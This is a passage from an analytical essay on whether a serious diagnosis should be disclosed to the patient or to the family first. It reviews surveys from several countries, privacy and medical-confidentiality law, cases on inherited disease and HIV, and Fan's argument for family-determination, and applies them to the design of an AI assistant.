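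When the Mumbai patients were asked how knowing the future course of the illness would affect decisions, 53.2% said it would make no difference because the family made the decisions. A patient may want to hear everything and still leave the choice of treatment to a son, so an assistant should not infer from a family's control over treatment that the patient does not want to know.

About a third of the patients thought that knowing the name and seriousness of the illness could make its course worse, compared with 72.4% of caregivers. The evidence for this belief is mixed. Montazeri, Tavoli and colleagues surveyed 142 Iranian patients for *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and quality of life in cancer patients* (2009) and found that those unaware of their diagnosis had better physical, social and emotional functioning, as Hira and colleagues report. But a survey taken at one point in time cannot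 show that not knowing kept them well, since people who feel well have less reason to suspect cancer. A later review of 23 studies, cited by Hu and colleagues, found that disclosure did not harm patients' overall quality of life and that fully informed patients had considerably more vitality.

In Saudi Arabia, opinion appears to be more in favour of telling the patient. *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis* (Malli, Al-Jifree and colleagues, 2026) surveyed patients, relatives and staff at a hospital in Jeddah, along with visitors to four shopping malls, between 2019 and 2021. Of the respondents, 90.5% thought a patient should learn of a cancer diagnosis, but only about 60% thought the patient should be the first to receive bad news. Most of the others chose a spouse or close relative. Many respondents therefore wanted the family told first but still thought the patient should be told,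 which a yes-or-no question about telling the patient would not have shown.

In the same study, 43% of the respondents labelled "cancer patients" agreed that a doctor should withhold information at a relative's request, compared with 28% of the public and 11% of health workers. But this group of 203 evidently combines about 84 patients with about 118 relatives, so the published figures cannot show what the patients alone thought.

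Only 6.7% of the Saudi health workers supported telling the patient about "any possible poor or unfavorable prognosis", yet 92.5% supported reporting every significant change in the patient's condition or expected outcome. The two questions overlap so much that the wording probably explains part of the difference. Perhaps some respondents took "any possible" to mean speculation.

Secondary accounts can further confuse patients' views with other people's. The Catholic Health Association's *Care Across Cultures* (2012) refers to studies of patients in China, Taiwan, Lebanon and elsewhere in which the majority saw value in not disclosing a diagnosis. Judging by their titles, the sources in its footnotes include a survey of the Lebanese public, a Taiwanese study from "a professional perspective" and an article on the Chinese model of informed consent. These are poor evidence of what patients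 want. Montazeri and colleagues cite a study of terminally ill patients in Taiwan whose answers did not support the idea that Asian patients have different preferences about being told.

### What people believe and what they do

A person may also believe in telling patients and not do it. In a survey of 190 medical staff in Nanjing, again as reported by Hu and colleagues, 134 (70.5%) supported telling patients directly, but 137 (72.1%) left the decision to the family in practice, so at least 81 must have done both. Hu and colleagues mention that doctors also turn to relatives because of high treatment costs, scarce resources and a wish to avoid conflict, so custom is only part of the explanation.

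Italian doctors reported a similar gap between their views and their practice. In *Physicians' attitudes to and problems with truth-telling to cancer patients*, about 45% of 675 doctors in the northern city of Udine said patients should in principle always learn the diagnosis, but only 25% said they always disclosed it.

*Communication with cancer patients* (Naghavi, Salimi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 153 people in Iran who were caring for a relative with cancer. Of these caregivers, 83% agreed that it is better for the patient to know, and 92.8% said that they would want to know if they had cancer themselves. Yet of the 127 who answered a question about their own relative, 81 (64%) said that nobody had ever talked to the patient about the cancer. The caregivers may not have known about every conversation, since a doctor may have spoken to some patients alone. *Attitudes toward Telling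 the Truth to Cancer Patients in Iran*, an earlier survey, similarly found that only 35.3% of 150 patients knew their diagnosis and 7.3% their prognosis.

Given these findings, a "norm" could mean either what people approve of or what they usually do. Most Nanjing doctors support telling the patient when asked what is right, but in practice most turn to the family. An assistant that learned Chinese practice from descriptions of ordinary hospital life might therefore reproduce a custom that many of the people who follow it do not endorse.

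Patients who are not told their diagnosis sometimes work it out anyway. *Conspiracy of Silence in Head and Neck Cancer Diagnosis* (Saldivia-Siracusa, Dos Santos and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2011 Chinese study of people with cancer of the mouth, face or jaw. Of 97 who knew their diagnosis, 20 had been told by doctors and 17 by relatives. The other 60 had worked it out, for example by reading their medical records or noticing that their relatives behaved differently. A patient with a medical record and an AI assistant could now do so much faster.

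### How norms have changed

American doctors once preferred to keep a cancer diagnosis from the patient. The American Medical Association's code of 1847 called on doctors to withhold bad news that they thought would harm the patient. In a questionnaire of 1961, 90% of the doctors who responded still preferred not to tell a patient about cancer. Novack, Plumer and colleagues (1979), in *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient*, put the same questionnaire to 699 medical staff at a university hospital in 1977, and 97% of those who replied preferred to tell. (The Catholic Health Association dates the second survey to 1997, which would make the change look twenty years slower than it was.)

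Only 264 of the 699 staff replied, and those who favoured openness may have been more willing to answer. Even if all 435 who did not reply opposed telling patients, about 37% of the staff would still have favoured it, well above the roughly 10% in 1961. Both surveys recorded preferences, so they do not establish how many patients were told their diagnosis.

The reversal took sixteen years, less than one medical career. Doctors in 1977 gave more weight to their medical school and hospital training than doctors in 1961 had. The Catholic Health Association also credits the patients' rights movement, the rise of informed consent and changes in the law. The practice changed without a wholesale change in American culture, so concealment was not a fixed part of that culture in 1961.

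Japan seems to have moved in the same direction. In 1995, Blackhall and colleagues listed it among the countries where doctors rarely told patients they had cancer. In a later survey of 246 members of the Japanese public, *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis*, 85.4% wanted full disclosure of the diagnosis if they had cancer. Only 32.2% wanted a full answer at once about how long they might live, while half wanted a partial one.

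Two surveys compared whether doctors in Japan and the United States tell children their diagnosis. Parsons and colleagues, as summarised by Hira and colleagues, surveyed 350 American and 362 Japanese doctors who treated children with cancer. The American doctors told the child more consistently, while the Japanese doctors' practice varied with their own attitudes and the culture of their workplace. *Investigation of Fertility Preservation Education Videos for Pediatric Patients* surveyed 325 doctors in Japan and 46 in the United States in 2019 and 2020. Of the Japanese doctors, 80.5% told children aged 7 to 9 directly, and 92.1% told those aged 15 to 17. All the American doctors told children of every age, although the American sample was small.

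Parents normally make decisions for a young child, so these figures are weak evidence about a competent man of 71. They do suggest that an assistant relying on accounts of Japan from the early 1990s would now be wrong about most Japanese children's cancer doctors. Practice may have changed more for some diseases than for others. In a 2011 Japanese study that Saldivia-Siracusa and colleagues reviewed, doctors disclosed the diagnosis to only 44.3% of patients under 60 with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

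### Guessing from group membership

Blackhall's survey allows a rough estimate of how often an assistant would go wrong if it used only a patient's ethnicity to decide whether the patient should hear the diagnosis. Telling all 200 Korean American respondents would go against the stated view of 53% of them, while telling none would go against the view of the other 47%. The table converts the percentages for all four groups into numbers of people.

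| Group | Disagree if the assistant tells everyone | Disagree if it tells no one |
|---|---|---|
| Korean American | 106 | 94 |
| Mexican American | 70 | 130 |
| European American | 26 | 174 |
| African American | 24 | 176 |
| All 800 | 226 | 574 |

An assistant that ignored ethnicity and told everybody would go against the views of 226 of the 800 respondents, or 28%. The best rule based on ethnicity is to follow the majority in each group, which means telling everyone except the Korean Americans. An assistant that knew every respondent's ethnicity and followed this rule would go against the views of 214, or 27%, which is 12 fewer people. It would also treat Korean Americans differently from everybody else and be wrong about what nearly half of them thought.

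The calculation counts both kinds of mistake equally, but they may not be equally bad. Let *p* be the share of a group that favours telling, *W* the harm of withholding the diagnosis from someone who favours telling, and *T* the harm of telling someone who does not. Telling does less expected harm when *p* × *W* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *T*, which means *T*/*W* is less than *p*/(1 − *p*). That threshold is about 6.7 for the European Americans, 1.9 for the Mexican Americans and 0.89 (0.47/0.53) for the Korean Americans. The Korean Americans are so evenly split that a small change in how someone weighs the two harms reverses the answer. If wrongly withholding is even 13% worse than wrongly telling, the assistant should tell them as well. The survey provides no evidence on how to weigh the two harms.

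More detail about a person improves some guesses. Among Korean Americans aged 81 or over, a rule of not telling would go against the views of 25%, compared with 47% of Korean Americans overall. Among those under 81, 52% favoured telling, so the assistant's guess would be wrong about half the time either way.

The choice of statistic also matters, because figures on cancer disclosure in China support different approaches. The finding that 89.6% of patients want to know supports telling the patient, while the finding that 72.1% of Nanjing staff leave it to the family supports asking the relatives. The finding that 50% of relatives conceal the diagnosis gives no clear direction. None of these figures was measured among emigrants, such as a man who left Nanjing for Toronto.

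Blackhall and colleagues advise doctors to ask patients whether they want to receive information and make decisions themselves or have their families do so, and to respect either answer. This allows Korean Americans to leave these matters to their families if they prefer, without imposing that arrangement on the 47% of Korean Americans in the study who believed a patient should be told of a metastatic cancer diagnosis.

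### What the surveys leave out

The Los Angeles respondents gave their opinion about "a patient", and people may want something different for themselves. The Iranian survey by Naghavi and colleagues asked both questions. Among people with no cancer in the family, 89.3% thought it better for a patient to know, but only 65.8% would want to know about their own cancer. Among caregivers, 83% thought it better for a patient to know, and 92.8% would want to know themselves. Because the two groups differed in opposite directions, the survey gives no simple way to estimate personal wishes from views about patients in general. The 47% in Los Angeles may therefore be higher or lower than the share of Korean Americans who wanted to be told themselves.

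Yes-or-no questions also miss the conditions people attach to their views. In *Refugee Family Health Brokers’ (FHBs’) Experiences with Health Care Providers*, a relative who helped a refugee deal with doctors said that people have a right to know what is going on with them, but that with cancer the doctor should first ask the family whether to tell the patient. A survey could record this person as supporting either norm.

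Much of the evidence is old. Everyone Blackhall and colleagues interviewed would now be over 95, so the survey describes their generation better than it describes Korean Americans today. The researchers recruited from senior centres in one urban region and used quotas instead of a random sample. Nearly all the studies concern cancer, which doctors can now often treat far better than when many patients assumed the diagnosis meant they would die. Relatives may view dementia or depression differently, and HIV or an inherited disease may affect their own health. The surveys also asked about doctors. Someone who wants a doctor to be frank may still think a daughter can use gentler words, and may have no settled view about an AI assistant writing them for her.

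A more basic objection is that looking for cultural differences between populations can hide the individual, if it treats all the members of a group as though their culture alone decided what they wanted. Erika Blacksher raised this concern in *Desperately Seeking Difference* (1998). She was responding to a change in bioethics. By the 1990s, critics had persuaded many bioethicists that their cases left out too much, because they described patients as isolated choosers without a family, culture or religion.

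The objection applies to the design of surveys like the one in Los Angeles. Researchers who recruit 200 people from each of four ethnic groups will report their results by ethnicity. Mexican Americans and European Americans differed by 22 percentage points on whether to tell a patient the diagnosis, but better-off and poorer Mexican Americans differed by 32. If the researchers had recruited by income instead, readers might remember the study as one about income differences.

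Blackhall and colleagues wrote that they did not want one set of moral rules for Korean Americans and another for European Americans, and did not expect doctors to predict any individual's attitude from their figures. They wanted doctors to know that some patients hold a family-centred view, so that they would think to ask. Developers of an AI assistant can reasonably use the figures in the same way. Because many competent adults prefer to leave news of a serious diagnosis to their families, developers have good reason to let patients state that preference, but a request to translate a medical letter into Chinese does not justify assuming that the patient holds it.

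## What relatives may be told: law, inherited disease and infection

A doctor who tells the wrong relative may break the law as well as offend the patient. The laws of the United States, Britain, France and China all treat the patient as the first person to inform, but they differ in how easily a doctor may involve relatives. The most detailed of these rules are written for hospitals, and many of them do not apply to AI companies.

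### What a clinician may tell a relative

In the United States, the main rule is the HIPAA (Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996) privacy rule. Its text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, is fairly permissive, despite the rule's reputation for preventing doctors from speaking in front of relatives. A hospital may tell a relative or close friend whatever is directly relevant to that person's part in the patient's care or in paying for it. If the patient is available and able to decide, the hospital can ask for his agreement, give him a chance to object, or reasonably infer from the circumstances that he does not mind. If a man brings his daughter into the consulting room and asks her to take notes, staff can probably infer that he does not mind. If he is unconscious, they judge whether telling her is in his best interests.

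Relatives can't use the same rule to keep the patient from learning his diagnosis. He has a right to see most of his record. The hospital may refuse for his own protection only if a licensed professional judges that seeing it is reasonably likely to endanger someone's life or physical safety. He can then have a second professional review the refusal. His children's fear that the word "cancer" would crush him does not meet that test, unless the professional thinks he might kill himself.

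The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a version of which Britain kept after leaving the EU, forbids organisations from handling health data unless a listed exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or medical care under a duty of secrecy. Each country's law of medical confidentiality, rather than the GDPR, determines what a doctor may tell a patient's daughter. In England a doctor normally needs the patient's consent, which may be implied. *Is this knowledge mine and nobody else's?*, a study of British patients' views, quotes guidance that allows disclosure even after an explicit refusal if the benefit to someone else or to society outweighs the patient's and the public's interest in secrecy. British law also allows a hospital to withhold part of a record that is likely to cause serious harm to the patient's physical or mental health, so a father's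 despair could be a reason to withhold part of his record in Leeds, though not in Chicago.

French doctors used to tell the family about a cancer before telling the patient, and some of this practice survives in the public health code, as quoted in a report of the French Sénat. When a diagnosis is grave, medical secrecy does not prevent the family from receiving the information they need to support the patient, unless the patient objects. Only a doctor may give the family this information or authorise someone else to. Under an article reproduced by French Business Law, a law firm's website, doctors must also respect a patient's wish not to know a diagnosis, except where other people risk infection. That wish has to be the patient's own, and the code gives relatives no power to decide what the patient hears.

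China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, is closer to patient-led disclosure than Chinese practice is. Article 1219 requires medical staff to explain the illness and its treatment to the patient. Before surgery or other special treatment, they must also explain the risks and alternatives and obtain the patient's explicit consent. If explaining these things to the patient is impossible or "inappropriate", they must explain them to close relatives and obtain the relatives' consent instead. The article does not define "inappropriate" or specify who decides. A doctor in Jiangsu who delays telling a patient at the family's request can cite this exception, but a patient who later sues can respond that the article requires staff to inform the patient by default. Article 1226 makes hospitals liable for disclosing a patient's records without consent. The habit of telling relatives first seems to go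 further than the code allows in ordinary cases, where nobody has asked whether the patient could bear the news.

### Which rules reach an AI assistant

HIPAA applies to most health-care providers, to health insurers and billing clearinghouses, and to contractors that handle records for them. It does not cover a company that offers an assistant directly to the public, but if the company supplies the same assistant to a hospital, it becomes a contractor and HIPAA applies to that service. When a patient authorises a hospital to release a record, the form must warn that the recipient may pass the record on and that HIPAA may no longer protect it. Other American laws still apply to a company that serves the public directly. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a business that breaks its own privacy promises, and Washington State passed a law on consumer health data in 2023.

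The GDPR covers nearly any organisation that handles the personal data of people in Europe, including AI companies. It exempts individuals acting in a "purely personal or household activity", so a woman in Lyon who texts her brother about their father's biopsy needs no legal ground for doing so. The EU's Court of Justice considered the limits of this exemption in 2003, under an earlier law. Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer, had written on a public web page that a colleague had injured her foot and was on part-time sick leave. The court held that this was health data and that publishing it to the whole internet was not a household activity.

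The exemption covers the user, but according to the GDPR's preamble, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for household activities. Explicit consent must come from the person the data are about, so when the woman in Lyon accepts an assistant's terms, she consents only for herself and not for her father. The company then needs another ground for handling his diagnosis, and the exceptions for medical care and emergencies do not fit a consumer chatbot well. Read strictly, the regulation would leave the company without a clear basis for explaining the biopsy to her, even though she could discuss it with anyone in the family.

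Canada and China also exempt private individuals. In the table, PIPEDA is Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, and PIPL is China's Personal Information Protection Law. PIPL treats health information as sensitive, and a company that relies on consent to handle it must get separate consent.

| Law | A relative acting privately | A company offering an assistant to the public |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA (United States) | Outside the law | Outside the law, unless it works for a provider or insurer |
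| GDPR (EU and Britain) | Exempt for purely personal or household activity | Covered |
| PIPEDA (Canada) | Exempt for personal or domestic purposes | Covered |
| PIPL (China) | Exempt for personal or family affairs | Covered if it handles the data in China or serves people there |

### The law and the Toronto report

In the invented case, Ontario's health privacy act governs the hospital, which would generally have needed the father's express consent to give the report to his daughter. The hospital gave the report to him instead, and he showed it to her. No health privacy law restricts what she does with it at home.

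PIPEDA covers the AI company that receives her upload. The act generally requires consent from the person the information is about. The father has not given it explicitly, though it could be argued that he agreed to the means his daughter chose when he asked her to read the report for him. Because he cannot read the language, a court might find that he expected her to use a dictionary or a translation program. It might be less willing to find that he expected a company to keep the photograph.

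None of these laws forbids the softened translation. Privacy law restricts who may receive information and gives people rights against organisations that hold it, but it does not oblige a daughter to tell her father everything she knows. He could demand the full report from the hospital, and PIPEDA gives him a right to ask the AI company what it holds about him. It is unclear whether typing "what does my report say?" into his daughter's account counts as such a request, because legislators had letters and identity checks in mind.

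If the daughter sends the copy to Nanjing herself, both Canadian and Chinese law treat it as a family matter. If the assistant sends it, the company is handling the father's diagnosis again, with the same doubt about his consent. PIPL covers data handled in China and, in some circumstances, services aimed at people there, so it does not apply to the father in Canada merely because he comes from China. If the brother uploads his copy to a Chinese chatbot in Nanjing, the chatbot's company must comply with PIPL, but he remains exempt. Article 1219 binds neither of the children, because neither is treating their father.

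The law therefore allows the daughter to do nearly everything she wants to do, while the company still has to address questions about consent and storage. A developer could comply with all four laws and still have to decide whether to leave out the word "cancer". It could decide by treating the law of the place of care as the family's norm, but the law does not require this.

### Inherited disease: whose information is it?

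So far the brother has wanted the report because it concerns his father, but he might also need some of it for his own medical care. Most stomach cancers are not inherited, but a few arise from a gene variant that each child of a carrier has a 50% chance of inheriting. If the father had such a variant, his test result would contain medical information about both his children.

In 2004, Michael Parker and Anneke Lucassen compared two ways of treating a genetic test result to two kinds of bank account. In the *personal account* model, the result belongs to the person tested. Doctors keep it confidential, and telling a relative without consent is a rare exception that needs a justification. In the *joint account* model, the result belongs to the whole family. *Exploring the potential duty of care in clinical genomics under UK law* explains that doctors would routinely share it with relatives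 at risk, unless this put the patient in danger of serious harm. The models differ most when a doctor knows little about the family and has no particular reason to share or withhold the result. The doctor would then say nothing under the personal account model but tell the relatives under the joint account model.

The case for a joint account is that relatives share genes, so a variant found in an aunt is not unique to her and may also be in her niece. *Using a genetic test result in the care of family members* discusses a woman called Helen who already knows that a disease runs in her family. Her doctors could tell her that they have found the responsible variant without telling her that they found it in her aunt. Leaving out the aunt removes much of the objection to sharing the information, but this works badly in small or quarrelling families, where Helen would guess at once who had been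 tested.

*Cascade counselling and testing. Recommendations of the European Society of Human Genetics* (de Wert, van El and colleagues, 2025) rejects both models in their pure form. It starts from confidentiality but allows a doctor to override it if four conditions hold. The doctor must have made reasonable efforts to obtain consent. Silence must be very likely to lead to harm, and the relative must be very likely to use the information to avert it. The harm must be serious and fall on an identifiable person. The doctor must pass on only the genetic information needed to diagnose or treat the disease. This seems the soundest of the three positions, because it allows a doctor to tell a relative about a risk they need to know about without treating the patient's whole diagnosis as family property.

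The conditions treat a genetic finding differently from other details of the father's cancer, though the brother might ask for both at once. If a test did find a variant, he would need to know which one so that a doctor in Nanjing could test him for it, but he would not need to know the stage of his father's tumour. A pathology report that describes a tumour usually doesn't show whether the cancer is inherited, so in the invented case his only claim to a copy is his interest as a son.

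The joint account model also differs from family-led disclosure, though the two are easy to confuse. It gives relatives access to a result that bears on their own health, but it does not let anyone keep the result from the patient. A daughter who concealed an inherited risk from her brother would also violate it. An assistant therefore cannot defend the softened translation by calling the diagnosis a joint account.

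Open refusals to tell relatives are reportedly rare. *Approaching confidentiality at a familial level in genomic medicine*, a focus group study of health professionals, reports that patients more often agree to pass on the news and then put it off, so a relative may arrive at the clinic years later knowing nothing. In inherited heart disease, de Wert and colleagues report, only about 40% of relatives at risk take up counselling and testing. Many patients find the conversation difficult or don't understand the result well enough to explain it. The evidence is mixed on whether having professionals contact relatives helps. In one study of families with variants in the *BRCA* genes, which raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, direct contact nearly doubled the number of relatives tested. But in a randomised trial in inherited heart disease, letting patients choose who would inform their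 relatives did not change uptake.

De Wert and colleagues recommend that clinics help patients identify the relatives at risk, plan how to reach them, and send a letter. An assistant can help with all of this when the patient asks, and no one has a reason to object under either model of the account.

### ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust

An English case shows how the two interests can conflict. A man killed his wife in 2007, and a court convicted him of manslaughter on the ground of diminished responsibility. He went to a secure psychiatric hospital. By July 2009 his doctors thought he probably had Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disease that each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting. He refused to let them tell his two daughters, because the news might influence whether they had children. One daughter, whom the court called ABC, became pregnant that month.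 Tests confirmed his disease in November, and she gave birth in April 2010.

She learned of her father's diagnosis in August 2010 when a doctor accidentally told her, according to NHS Resolution's *Case of note*. In 2013 she tested positive herself. She sued three public bodies, arguing that they should have overridden her father's confidentiality while she could still have ended the pregnancy.

In February 2020, Mrs Justice Yip found that the trust running the psychiatric hospital had owed ABC a legal duty to balance her interest in knowing against her father's and the public's interest in confidentiality. The duty arose from the trust's close relationship with ABC, who had attended family therapy there. Its staff knew about her pregnancy and circumstances and had foreseen that not telling her might harm her. The geneticists had no such relationship with her and owed her no such duty. Quarterly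 Medical Law Review's *ABC v St George’s Healthcare NHS Trust & Ors* (2020) notes that the judge declined to confine the duty to genetic disease, since doctors in other fields also discover serious risks to people who are not their patients.

ABC still lost the case. Her father's psychiatrist had consulted a geneticist and other clinicians before deciding to keep the secret, and the expert witnesses at the trial disagreed about whether that was right. The judge concluded that a responsible body of doctors would have done the same. She also doubted that ABC would have obtained a test and an abortion in the short time available. After learning of the disease, ABC had not wanted her own pregnant sister told, and the judge thought it would be unduly harsh to hold the trust liable for a choice ABC later made herself.

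Lawyers and policy specialists disagree about how much the judgment changed the law. PHG Foundation's *After ABC v St George's* (2020) describes a new legal duty that is narrower than existing professional guidance. NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the health service, says the judge applied existing principles to unusual facts. The foundation's account of the duty seems closer to the judgment, because ABC's lawyers had argued for a new duty to a relative and the judge recognised it. But the duty is to weigh disclosure properly, and a doctor who does so and reasonably decides not to disclose has met it.

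The judgment does not extend this duty to software companies, but a household assistant can still hold one relative's secret while advising another whose decision depends on it. Suppose ABC's father had discussed his tests on a shared account, and ABC had later used that account to ask about her pregnancy. His psychiatrist could consult colleagues, speak to him again and offer ABC support in therapy if she had to be told. When the same question arose about her sister, an ethics committee met and voted. The doctors had good reasons to hesitate, and an assistant would have much weaker grounds than they did for breaking a confidence, because it would have taken none of these steps before disclosing the disease in a chat.

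### France's duty to tell

French law makes the patient responsible for informing relatives about inherited disease. According to French Business Law's *Article L1131-1 of the French Public Health Code*, a doctor who orders a genetic test must first explain how not telling relatives the result could affect them, and the doctor and patient must agree in writing on how relatives would be told. If the test finds an anomaly that may cause a serious condition, the patient must inform the relatives who may be affected, provided that prevention or care is available to them and the patient has or can obtain their contact details.

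A patient who does not want to inform relatives personally can ask the doctor in writing to do it. The doctor then writes to the relatives, saying only that family medical information may concern them and inviting them to see a specialist in genetics. The letter leaves out the patient's name, the anomaly and the risk. The first doctor tells the specialist what the anomaly is, so that a relative can have the right test. A decree published in the Journal officiel (2023) updated the procedure, including for screening newborns.

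The arrangement resembles a joint account in what it requires of patients, but it gives doctors less power than it may appear to. De Wert and colleagues summarise it as allowing the doctor to contact the relatives when the patient does not wish to, but the article requires the patient's written request. If a living, competent patient neither tells the relatives nor asks the doctor to, the doctor has no authority under the article to contact them, although the patient may be liable for the harm. In France, ABC's father would probably have had a duty to inform his daughters, because genetic counselling counts as prevention under the article, even though Huntington's disease has no cure. His doctors would still have been unable to write to them against his will.

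Anonymity also depends on what relatives already know. If a man has just had his stomach removed, his son will know whose test prompted the letter. An assistant drafting such a letter for a French patient could leave out the name and the disease, as the doctor's letter does, but should warn the patient that relatives may guess who was tested.

### HIV and the 59% figure

A relative's claim to know about an infection can be weak, because it depends on how the infection spreads. HIV does not pass through shared meals, bathrooms or ordinary household contact, so the patient's parents are not at risk. A sexual partner may be at risk, although effective treatment prevents sexual transmission. HIPAA's rule is also based on exposure. It lets a hospital notify someone who may have been exposed to a communicable disease if another law authorises the hospital to do so, and it does not mention relatives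 as such.

Many people would tell the family anyway. Al Zomia, AlHefdhi and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Saudi Physicians’ Approaches to Communicate Bad News and Bridging Generational Gaps*, repeat a finding that 59% of Saudi physicians would inform the family of an HIV diagnosis without the patient's consent. The figure does not come from their own survey, and the original study is missing from their reference list. (By coincidence, 59.1% of the 782 physicians they did survey said that they break bad news to the patient, so the two numbers are easy to confuse.)

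*Information disclosure and decision-making* (Mobeireek, Al-Kassimi and colleagues, 2008) surveyed 321 doctors and 264 patients in six Saudi cities, using a questionnaire that other researchers had already given to doctors and patients in the United States and Japan. The questionnaire described an unmarried woman who knows she has HIV. Her doctor has good reason to think that her family want to find out and may be able to help her. Respondents said whether the doctor should tell the family even if she does not want them to know.

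| Country | Doctors who would tell the family | Patients who would tell the family |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 14% | 37% |
| Japan | 55% | 73% |
| Saudi Arabia | 59% | 81% |

"Without consent" is therefore too mild a summary, because the woman in the question had objected. It also leaves out that the question described the family as willing to help. Respondents who agreed may have been picturing kind parents, so we can't tell from the figure how many would tell a family they knew nothing about. Three quarters of the Saudi patients and 87.5% of the doctors were men, and they were asked about a woman's secret. The data are also about twenty years old, from a time when fewer people with HIV could expect a normal life on treatment.

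The same doctors answered quite differently about incurable cancer. For that diagnosis, 67% agreed that the doctor should tell the patient and let the patient decide whether the family should know. If nearly everyone answered both questions, at least 26% of the doctors would leave that choice to a patient with cancer but take it from a woman with HIV. Mobeireek and colleagues attribute the HIV result to stigma. They say respondents saw the infection as a grave moral matter that called for the family's early involvement. So a developer cannot assume that people who defend a patient's privacy about one disease will defend it about a more stigmatized one, even though stigma is what makes exposure dangerous.

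Mobeireek and colleagues remark that the respondents did not seem concerned that the family might ill-treat the patient, but the questionnaire printed in their paper did not ask about this. The 81% is good evidence that many Saudi patients of that period thought families had a claim to know, but it is not evidence that telling families is safe.

### When a relative is the danger

A woman whose family learns that she has HIV may be beaten, or lose her home or her chance of marrying. Relatives who discover a pregnancy may press a woman to end it or to continue it, and some will attack her if they think she has dishonoured them. ABC's father kept his diagnosis from his daughters because he had his own wishes about their having children. A husband may use his wife's record of mental illness against her in a custody dispute, or to persuade others that she cannot manage her money. Where there is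 abuse at home, a medical letter may put the patient in danger, because it can show that she has told a doctor how she got her injuries.

These patients have more to fear from a relative than from a stranger, who could do much less with the same facts. The usual argument for family-led disclosure, that the family will protect a frightened patient, holds only if the family wants to protect them. Someone reading only the request cannot tell whether it does, because a worried mother and a controlling one can both ask what the tablets in their daughter's drawer are for.

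American law sometimes lets health providers withhold information even from a relative who has formal authority to act for the patient. Under the regulations in the eCFR, a health professional may refuse a patient's representative access to the record if access is reasonably likely to cause substantial harm to the patient or someone else. Staff who report suspected abuse to the authorities must normally tell the patient, but they need not tell a representative they believe is responsible for the abuse. A clinic must also accommodate a patient's reasonable request to receive messages at another address or by other means, and it may not demand a reason.

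The patient's other protections have more gaps. A hospital can refuse a standing request to keep information from relatives, although it is not allowed to tell them if the patient is competent, available to be asked, and objects. None of these rules covers a consumer assistant, which might save a summary of a pregnancy test to a shared memory or show the title of a chat about HIV on the family tablet.

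Developers would do well to copy the rule about addresses. A user who asks an assistant to keep a conversation out of memory, or not to mention a clinic in the family calendar, should not have to explain that she is afraid of her husband, because he might find the explanation.

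## Moral arguments for patient-led and family-led disclosure

Moral arguments directly address whether the Toronto father ought to hear his diagnosis before his children decide what to do about it, a question that the surveys and the law do not settle. But most of these arguments support a narrower conclusion than their defenders want.

### Arguments for telling the patient first

The usual argument for patient-led disclosure appeals to self-determination. A competent adult is entitled to decide what happens to his body, and he can't do that without knowing the facts, so he is entitled to them. The American physician Edmund Pellegrino defended this argument in 1992 as valid for all human beings, according to *Truth Telling to the Patient* (2000) by his critic Ruiping Fan.

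The argument gives the father a right to hear the diagnosis but no duty to hear it, so he is using the same right if he says "tell my daughter and spare me". Patient-led disclosure also requires his permission before relatives are told, and the argument doesn't support that, because he can make every decision about his treatment even if his son in Nanjing knows about the tumour. A defender must add that people should control who knows about their illnesses, and Nissenbaum denies that privacy is a right to control information about oneself.

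Some critics doubt that a sick person is the best judge of what he wants. Fan (2015), in *Family-Oriented Informed Consent*, summarises the philosopher Jue Wang's view that illness can leave a patient's own voice frustrated and ambiguous, while relatives who have shared his life can tell which treatment suits that life. This is a good reason to involve relatives in the decision, but they can only help him work out what he wants if he knows what the choice is about.

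Another argument for telling patients the truth is that someone who may die soon often has things to finish. Only he knows what they all are, and he can't finish them in time unless he knows that time is short. Even Fan accepts that a patient may reasonably press for the truth if he has something very important to rearrange. But this exception is hard to use, because the father would have to suspect he was dying before he could invoke it, and his children could hardly ask about unfinished business without making him suspicious.

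One argument for telling patients the truth rests on trust rather than individual rights. Patients have to rely on what doctors tell them, and if doctors routinely give false comfort, patients have reason to doubt true comfort too. Nie argues in *The “Cultural Differences” Argument and Its Misconceptions* that lying therefore damages trust, which individualists and communitarians both value. He cites a survey of 302 cancer patients in Wuhan, which concluded that "protective" secrecy had made patients distrust medical staff and worry more about how ill they were.

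A defender of family-led disclosure might answer that a doctor who says "it's only a lump" deceives nobody if everyone knows that doctors play down serious diagnoses. But then the words can't reassure anyone, because patients hear them whether or not the lump is harmless. Similarly, if an assistant will quietly soften a pathology report whenever a relative asks, patients who rely on it for translations can't be sure that a reassuring one is accurate.

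Finally, relatives may have interests of their own, and a patient can't object to a decision he has never heard about. This is a reason not to let relatives control the news unless the patient has chosen to trust them with it. Fan, who defends family-led disclosure, had heard of Chinese families who kept patients in a vegetative state on ventilators for years because the government continued certain privileges while the patients lived. He replies that a patient in an individualist system might also insist on staying alive at any cost. This doesn't answer the objection, because such a patient would not be suffering for someone else's benefit. But the example is weak support for patient-led disclosure, since nobody could have told an unconscious patient anything. The argument is much stronger for competent patients whose relatives could use the news against them.

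### Fan's principle of family-determination

Fan, a philosopher at the City University of Hong Kong, is the best-known defender of family-led disclosure. He set out his principle of family-determination in *Self-Determination vs. Family-Determination* (1997). Under what he calls the Western principle of autonomy, a competent patient has the final say and judges by his own idea of a good life. Under the East Asian principle, the whole family has the final say, and it should seek the patient's best interests according to an objective idea of the good that the community shares. The argument for it runs as follows:

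1. The family, rather than the individual, is the basic self-governing unit of society.
2. One member's serious illness is a problem for the whole unit.
3. A self-governing unit has final authority over its own problems.
4. The family therefore has final authority over the illness, including what the sick member hears about it.

Fan bases the first premise on the Confucian teaching that Heaven arranges for each person to be born into a family and live inseparably from it. He adds that a sick man should not be burdened with listening to a physician he does not know or signing forms. The most contested conclusion of *Truth telling in medicine* (2004), which Fan wrote with a co-author, is that doctors may lie when this is necessary to serve the patient's best interests as the family sees them.

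Fan insists that "the family" includes the patient, and that neither the patient nor the relatives hold exclusive power. But a father who doesn't know there is a decision to make can't share in it. If his children choose what he hears, part of the family has acted for the whole. Fan's principle therefore supports a joint decision better than it supports concealment.

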